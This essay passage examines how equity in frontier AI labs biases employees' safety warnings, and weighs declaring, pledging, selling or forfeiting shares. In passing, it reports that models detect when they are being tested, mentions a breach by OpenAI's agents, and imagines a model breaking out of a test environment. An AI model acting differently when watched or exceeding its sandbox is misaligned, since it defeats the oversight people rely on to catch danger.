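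Listeners can make this adjustment only if they know that the speaker has shares. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, but experiments suggest that disclosure can do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of jars of coins, with some advisers earning more when the guesses were too high. People who were told about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers who had to declare it exaggerated more than those who didn't.

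Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found the same pattern in advice about house prices and tested two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects listeners to discount what she says. She may also feel morally free to exaggerate because she has warned them. Cain and colleagues still think transparency may do more good than harm, as long as listeners can understand the declaration and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

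Later studies disagree about how well this holds outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also used coin jars, but let advisers build up a reputation. They report that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, but that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in other experiments. But they doubt many of the encouraging results, because disclosure works best in laboratories when it makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

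Lab employees probably have less freedom to exaggerate than someone describing a jar of coins to a stranger, because they have reputations to protect and rival experts can contradict them in public. But Moore's experiments suggest that much of their bias would be sincere, and Cain and Banker's argument implies that declarations help least with sincere bias. A declaration of shares in an AI lab also doesn't show which way the adviser wants to push listeners, which the coin-jar listeners could work out.

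Giving up the shares sends a clearer message. Coxon could tell Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." A suspicious listener could reply that fear of powerful AI might raise the value of the OpenAI shares Coxon still held.

### Shareholders who spoke in 2026

Many people with stakes in frontier labs spoke up in 2026. Ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, Hubinger, who still led alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. An employee with shares had an unusually strong reason not to alarm investors then, unless alarming them would raise the share price.

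Hubinger's statement shows that a large stake does not always keep people silent, but it is weaker evidence that stakes have no effect. Hubinger's job is to study how AI might go wrong, Anthropic itself has long discussed the danger, and its prospectus would soon mention existential risk. A general estimate of extinction risk therefore did the company little additional harm. An employee who revealed a failed test would take a much bigger risk.

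Petitions drew far larger numbers. The best known was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. On 28 July, the day it appeared, the letter had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The total passed 1,200 within a day or so, according to Fortune (2026).

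Signing was safer than these numbers suggest. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and that Anthropic publicly supported the petition. The petition did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and The Decoder found from the signatories' comments that they disagreed with one another. Yet 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

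Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had just refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. The signatories were therefore asking their employers to give up business, though one contract would hardly change the price of Alphabet's shares.

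OpenAI's staff also put pressure on their managers. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute over the company's politics, in which the president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped turn OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that staff also made political donations that sided with Anthropic against their own bosses.

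Curi's explanation is that the best researchers are so scarce that they have enormous power over their employers, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, the people with the most money at stake may also be the freest to speak. Someone who could retire doesn't need to fear dismissal, and a company that can't replace her has good reason to tolerate her opinions. A stake might therefore silence a recent hire whose shares haven't vested and embolden a senior colleague whose shares have. The three dismissals concerned confidential information rather than opinions, which suggests a limit to this freedom.

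### Telling bias from sincere belief

The agents in Moore's experiment were sincere, but their estimates were still millions of dollars out. Researchers like Hubinger may well be sincere too, as people often say in their defense, but a shareholder could honestly believe that the risk of extinction is 10% when she would have said 30%, or 3%, without her shares.

To detect that kind of bias, researchers would need to compare people who know the same things but hold different stakes. If a lab's share price doubles in March and it raises the exercise price of new options to match, people who joined in February have much more to gain than people who joined in April, though they do similar work. Researchers could anonymously survey both groups on how dangerous they think the next model will be. If the February group were consistently less worried, or more worried, the shares would be the most likely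 explanation. The Babcock and Loewenstein experiments were convincing because they assigned roles at random, and hiring dates are about as close to random assignment as a real company gets.

Another approach is to follow the same people as they sell. Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages, so an observer could check whether staff describe the danger differently after selling most of their stock. The results would be harder to interpret, because the most worried employees might sell first and everyone's views will change anyway as new models appear.

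Researchers could also copy Moore's private valuations by paying people for accuracy. Lab staff and well-informed outsiders could forecast events that anyone can check within a year, such as whether a new model will break out of a test environment. If shareholders' forecasts were too optimistic, their views on larger dangers would deserve less trust. But this method wouldn't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid for a correct one, and someone who is accurate about next year's tests may still be wrong about the next decade.

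The public statements of 2026 meet none of these conditions. The people who spoke chose to do so, the public mostly doesn't know how many shares they hold, and nobody recorded what their silent colleagues think. The people who spoke also chose their employers. Many people joined Anthropic because they already feared AI. Their shares can't have caused that fear, although they may since have strengthened or weakened it.

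Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned also has several possible explanations. They may worry more because they have more access to unreleased models. They may have joined early because they were already worried, which would also explain why they hold the largest stakes. Or their wealth may have made it easier to believe that their company is building the most important technology in history. A survey that recorded each person's hiring date, access to unreleased models and number of shares could help separate these explanations.

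## Whether a larger stake makes the duty stronger, and what to do with it

Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 may hold ten times as much stock as a colleague who joined in 2026 and does the same work. If profit adds to what a researcher owes, the early hire presumably owes more. But she also loses more if bad news about the company comes out, so she has more reason to keep such news to herself, or to decide that it isn't so bad.

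### What grows with the stake

Mara gained $5.2 million from her lab's haste if a slower Anthropic would have listed at half the price. On the same assumption, a colleague with the average staff holding of $44 million gained more than four times as much, so under the beneficiary-pays principle the colleague would owe more than four times as much.

The content of a warning doesn't grow with the stake in this way. If both women know about the same failed safety test, either can tell the public everything about it. But a larger stake can increase the trouble a person should accept to get the warning out. Mara has a reason to speak before Ines because she has made money from the danger, and by the same reasoning the colleague with $44 million should speak before Mara. The colleague also gains more by keeping quiet. If the news would cut the share price by 10%, silence is worth $1.04 million to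 Mara and about $4.5 million to the colleague, so Cicero's complaint about people who exploit their neighbours' ignorance applies more strongly to the colleague.

The other argument concerns cost. Most people think a duty to warn has limits, and that nobody has to ruin her family to publish a test result that regulators will probably ignore. Suppose that speaking out would cost a researcher $1 million in lost salary and legal fees. Without her aunt's inheritance, Ines has savings of $1.2 million and would have $200,000 left. Mara has $10 million and would have $9 million left. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth does her the same amount of good. On that assumption, the loss hurts Ines 17 times as much as it hurts Mara, who can hardly claim that she can't afford it.

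But a warning may also lower the share price, and a larger stake doesn't make that loss proportionally smaller. A 20% fall takes a fifth of the wealth of anyone whose money is all in the company, whether she holds $10 million or $44 million. A rich shareholder could therefore say that a warning threatens the source of her wealth.

I think the best answer to her is that she can't count the loss of money she had no right to.

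If Mara's lab had dealt justly with the public, her options would be worth $4.8 million. Her warning would have to halve the share price before she lost more than she had gained from the lab's haste. If a slower Anthropic would have been worth 80% as much, a 20% fall would be enough, so the threshold depends on a guess about what the lab would have been worth. A fall in the share price also does nothing for the people at risk, who receive none of the lost money.

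Being rich only removes an excuse for neglecting the duty; it doesn't create the duty. A large stake also isn't always wealth that someone can use. A new hire may have $10 million in unvested shares and a mortgage. If the lab dismissed her, she would lose all the shares. Speaking out is a greater financial risk for her than for a retired colleague with $2 million in the bank, so the cost argument should count only what a person already owns and could sell.

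### Why the same stake makes her a worse messenger

The evidence on bias suggests that Mara may misjudge the danger without knowing it, and that listeners have reason to discount what she tells them. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose his OpenAI equity rather than give up his right to criticise the company, which shows that a large stake does not always silence people, but few people have faced that choice and decided as he did.

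A judge who owns shares in a company that comes before her court hands the case to another judge, rather than trying harder to be fair. Labs could handle public warnings the same way if they employed plenty of well-informed people without shares, and Mara could then leave the matter to Ines. But labs pay most of their researchers partly in shares, so a rule that disqualified shareholders would disqualify almost everyone who is well informed.

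A researcher with a large financial stake can be compared to a surgeon on call who has been drinking. The surgeon still has a duty to a patient who arrives, though she is less fit to carry it out. She also had an earlier duty to stay sober, because she might have to operate. Similarly, a researcher who may one day have to tell the public something unwelcome has a reason to arrange her finances so that she can. If so, a large stake strengthens her duty while making her less able to fulfil it, and her first obligation is to reduce the conflict of interest.

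This is good advice for quiet periods but not for an emergency. Suppose Mara learns on Monday that a model has failed a safety test and that her lab will release it on Friday. The lock-up prevents her from selling most of her shares by then. Selling the rest before she speaks would probably be illegal, and she would also be profiting from the secret. She should speak first, declare her shares when she does, and deal with them afterwards. For quiet periods, US securities rules allow an insider to commit in advance to selling fixed amounts on fixed dates, as long as she has no important inside information when she sets up the plan. Mara could reduce her stake this way without choosing the moment of each sale.

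Keeping the shares would give her a financial reason to prevent some accidents, and some people would say she should keep them for that reason. An accident that shut down a city's hospitals, for example, would bring lawsuits and lower the share price. But the shares would also give her much the same reason to hide an accident that had already happened, and they would give her no added reason to prevent extinction, which would make every other investment worthless too.

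### Keeping the shares and declaring them

Mara's easiest choice is to keep all her holdings and tell the audience about them. Saying only that she "holds equity in Anthropic" would not help listeners much, since the same is true of someone with $10,000 in shares. She would need to give the number of shares and options, how many have vested, when she may sell them, whether she plans to, and what she holds in rival labs.

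Anthropic's founders already have to publish much of this. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes their stakes from the company's filing, which gives exact figures ranging from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse. Benjamin Mann has been with the company since its founding but is not in the ownership table, so the public doesn't know what he holds. The table is meant to show investors who controls the company, and it omits the stakes of most people who test the models.

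If Mara declares her shares, she keeps all of her gain and incentive, and listeners still can't tell which way the shares bias her. Declaring them does protect her from the accusation that she hid something, and she can combine it with any of the other choices.

### Promising to give the shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, each stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price, and the pledges together could come to more than $100 billion. A founder who honors the pledge gives away about $15.9 billion and keeps about $4 billion, roughly 400 times the value of Mara's options.

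Whether an 80% pledge gives up all the gain from the lab's haste again depends on the baseline, which is what the stake would have been worth if the lab had moved more slowly. If a slower Anthropic would have listed at half the price, half of a founder's stake came from haste, and the pledge more than covers it. If it would have been worth a tenth as much, nine-tenths of the stake came from haste, and the pledge falls short by a tenth of the stake, or about $2 billion.

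The pledge also leaves the founders' power unchanged. Fore quotes a January essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". The founders control Anthropic through a single special share, called Class F, which is voted by a separate company of theirs, so giving away ordinary shares need not weaken their control. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity, and that he still votes those shares though he no longer owns them.

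Pledging changes a founder's incentive less than it seems to. If the share price falls by 10%, a founder who has pledged 80% personally loses about $400 million, and the causes lose about $1.6 billion. Someone who cared only about their own money would now care a fifth as much about the price. But people who make pledges like this usually care about the causes too, so they still want the price to be high, and may even feel better about wanting it. People who are paid to argue a case can at least attribute their arguments to the money, as Moore and colleagues suggested, but a donor who plays down a danger to protect a fund for malaria nets has no such reminder of why they are arguing.

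Some of the people who check the labs also have an interest in the labs' share price. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the non-profit Redwood Research, which investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. A safety researcher outside the labs who owns no shares may therefore still need the price to hold up for her grant to be renewed.

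If Mara pledged 80% of her options, she would keep about $2.0 million, and a 10% fall would cost her about $208,000 instead of $1.04 million. But until she hands over the shares, listeners have more reason to trust her warning only if they trust her to keep the pledge.

### Selling

Anthropic's staff can sell part of their stock, but not quickly. They can sell up to 10% on the first trading day and another 35% after the 2026 results. Mara, who has options on 125,000 shares, could therefore sell 12,500 shares on the first day and another 43,750 after the results. If she sold at the listing price, she would make that price minus the $2.91 a share it costs her to exercise the options.

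| Stage | Shares she may sell | Her profit on them | Shares still held | What a 10% fall would then cost her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 12,500 | $1.0 million | 112,500 | $0.93 million |
| After the 2026 results | 43,750 | $3.5 million | 68,750 | $0.57 million |
| Later releases | 68,750 | $5.5 million | None | Nothing |

Even if she sells all she can as soon as she can, she will still have more than half her stake after the second sale. MarketWatch describes further releases roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, over about a year. Anthropic considered a similar arrangement before it listed, while weighing lock-ups longer than the customary 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

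It is less clear how the limits treat unvested shares. Nobody can sell a share before it vests, but the 10% could be calculated from all the shares an employee has been promised or only from those she already owns. Someone with 125,000 shares, half of them vested, could sell 12,500 on the first day under the first reading and 6,250 under the second.

The totals suggest that the 10% probably covers both vested and unvested awards. MarketWatch reports that directors, consultants, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. If that was 10% of their holdings, they held about 3.15 billion shares, which is close to the roughly 2.9 billion vested and unvested staff options and other awards that Cameron counted from the filing. This is not proof, because the same people also own ordinary shares, and nobody outside the company knows how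 many. Mara's options have all vested, so the answer makes no difference to her.

The lock-up also covers former staff, so a researcher who leaves with vested shares and criticises the company the next day may have a stake in its share price for another year.

Selling would remove Mara's incentive, but she would keep the gain as about $10 million in cash. If part of that money came from wrongdoing, selling would not change that. If the danger she knew about came to light, whoever bought the shares would bear the loss. She would also have to sell again each year if her employer kept giving her new stock, unless she asked to be paid in cash, which few people at a growing company would do.

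Listeners learn little from a sale by itself. The founders together sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That was about 1.4% of their shares, and people sell shares for reasons other than lost confidence, such as buying a house. Mara's sales would make her more believable only if she told people about them and had few shares left.

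### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before the first of them would have vested. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

Nobody has published the value of what Coxon gave up. By Benson's figures, people hired in 2026 held about $7.5 million to $15 million each at the listing price. If Coxon had a typical package that vested evenly over four years, an eighth of it would have vested at six months, so staying two more months would have brought him roughly $1 million to $2 million.

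In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing. He said models can now detect when someone is testing them, which is "just a daily fact" of working with them. He had not seen Anthropic cut corners on safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to start doing so.

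Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but objects to the popular story that a programmer looked at his work one day and became frightened. Goertzel argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either lab, and that a network of like-minded activists helped him time and publicise his exit.

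If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside Anthropic, since someone who arrived worried might have left worried whatever he saw there. The warning could still be true, and Coxon gave up the money even if he had planned to leave.

Coxon's gesture was also incomplete because he still holds shares in OpenAI. Someone who wanted to discredit him could point out that bad publicity for Anthropic might help its main rival. Listeners can't tell how much of his conflict of interest remains unless they know how large his OpenAI stake is.

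Leaving before vesting is the most convincing of the four choices, but it suits people who know the least. Coxon had seen four months of Anthropic's work, while Mara has seen four years of it. Her options have all vested, so she can no longer forfeit them by leaving and would have to give them away. If the public believed only people who had forgone their shares, it would listen mainly to new hires.

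| Choice | What happens to the gain | Incentive to protect the share price | Effect on a warning | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares and declare them | She keeps all of it | Unchanged | Listeners can discount it, but may not know in which direction | Almost none |
| Pledge 80% | She keeps a fifth | Smaller for her own money, unchanged for the causes | Slightly stronger, if listeners trust the pledge | Large, but later |
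| Sell when the rules allow | She keeps all of it, mostly as cash | Falls in stages over about a year | Stronger once she has few shares left | Tax, and any later rise in the price |
| Leave before vesting | She never receives it | None from that employer | Strongest | The unvested shares and the job |

### What a lab loses when worried people go

Departures also affect the people who stay and everyone who depends on them. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on.

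Suppose, with invented numbers, that four people on a team of ten are seriously worried, and that each has a 20% chance of speaking up if the lab hides a dangerous result. The chance that at least one speaks up is 59%. If two of the four resign in protest, it drops to 36%. The two who left can describe what they saw, but they won't know about the next result.

Insiders can also change what a company does, as OpenAI's staff did in the dispute over political spending that Lovely reported. This is limited evidence, because giving way on donations is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than delaying a model. Insiders' influence also weakens as a company grows. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its staff grew past 5,000, and some former allies in AI safety now see the company as a threat. Anthropic responds that it is still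 showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, which pushes its rivals to compete on safety.

In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal, which is to make the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally.

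Bengio's history suggests that selling shares may not be enough. He writes that for years he played down the dangers because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. His motive was love of the work, which a researcher can still feel after selling all her shares. Resigning might free her from that attachment, although people who resign may soon become just as attached to the view that made them leave.

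Bengio also has an interest in the answer, and he is open about it. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says in his letter that it needs people like his readers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. LawZero has no shareholders, so Bengio stands to gain staff rather than a higher share price, but the letter is still partly a job advertisement.

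Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he doubts that governments will restrain the labs "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". An evaluator who has worked at a lab can keep using what she learned there, provided the labs let her organisation see their models. Any shares she kept matter more in that job than in most others, because she would be judging the company that issued them. Benton gives his reasons for leaving in his post but does not say whether he kept any Anthropic stock.

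The strength of the case for staying depends on the person. A senior researcher who can delay a release has influence that nobody outside the lab could replace. A junior engineer whose managers have never changed a decision because of her gives up much less influence by leaving, even if her unvested shares make it feel otherwise. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position can check her reasons for staying by writing down, well before her next vesting date, what she expects her influence to achieve and by when. If that deadline passes and nothing has changed, her shares are more likely to be why she is staying than she may have thought.
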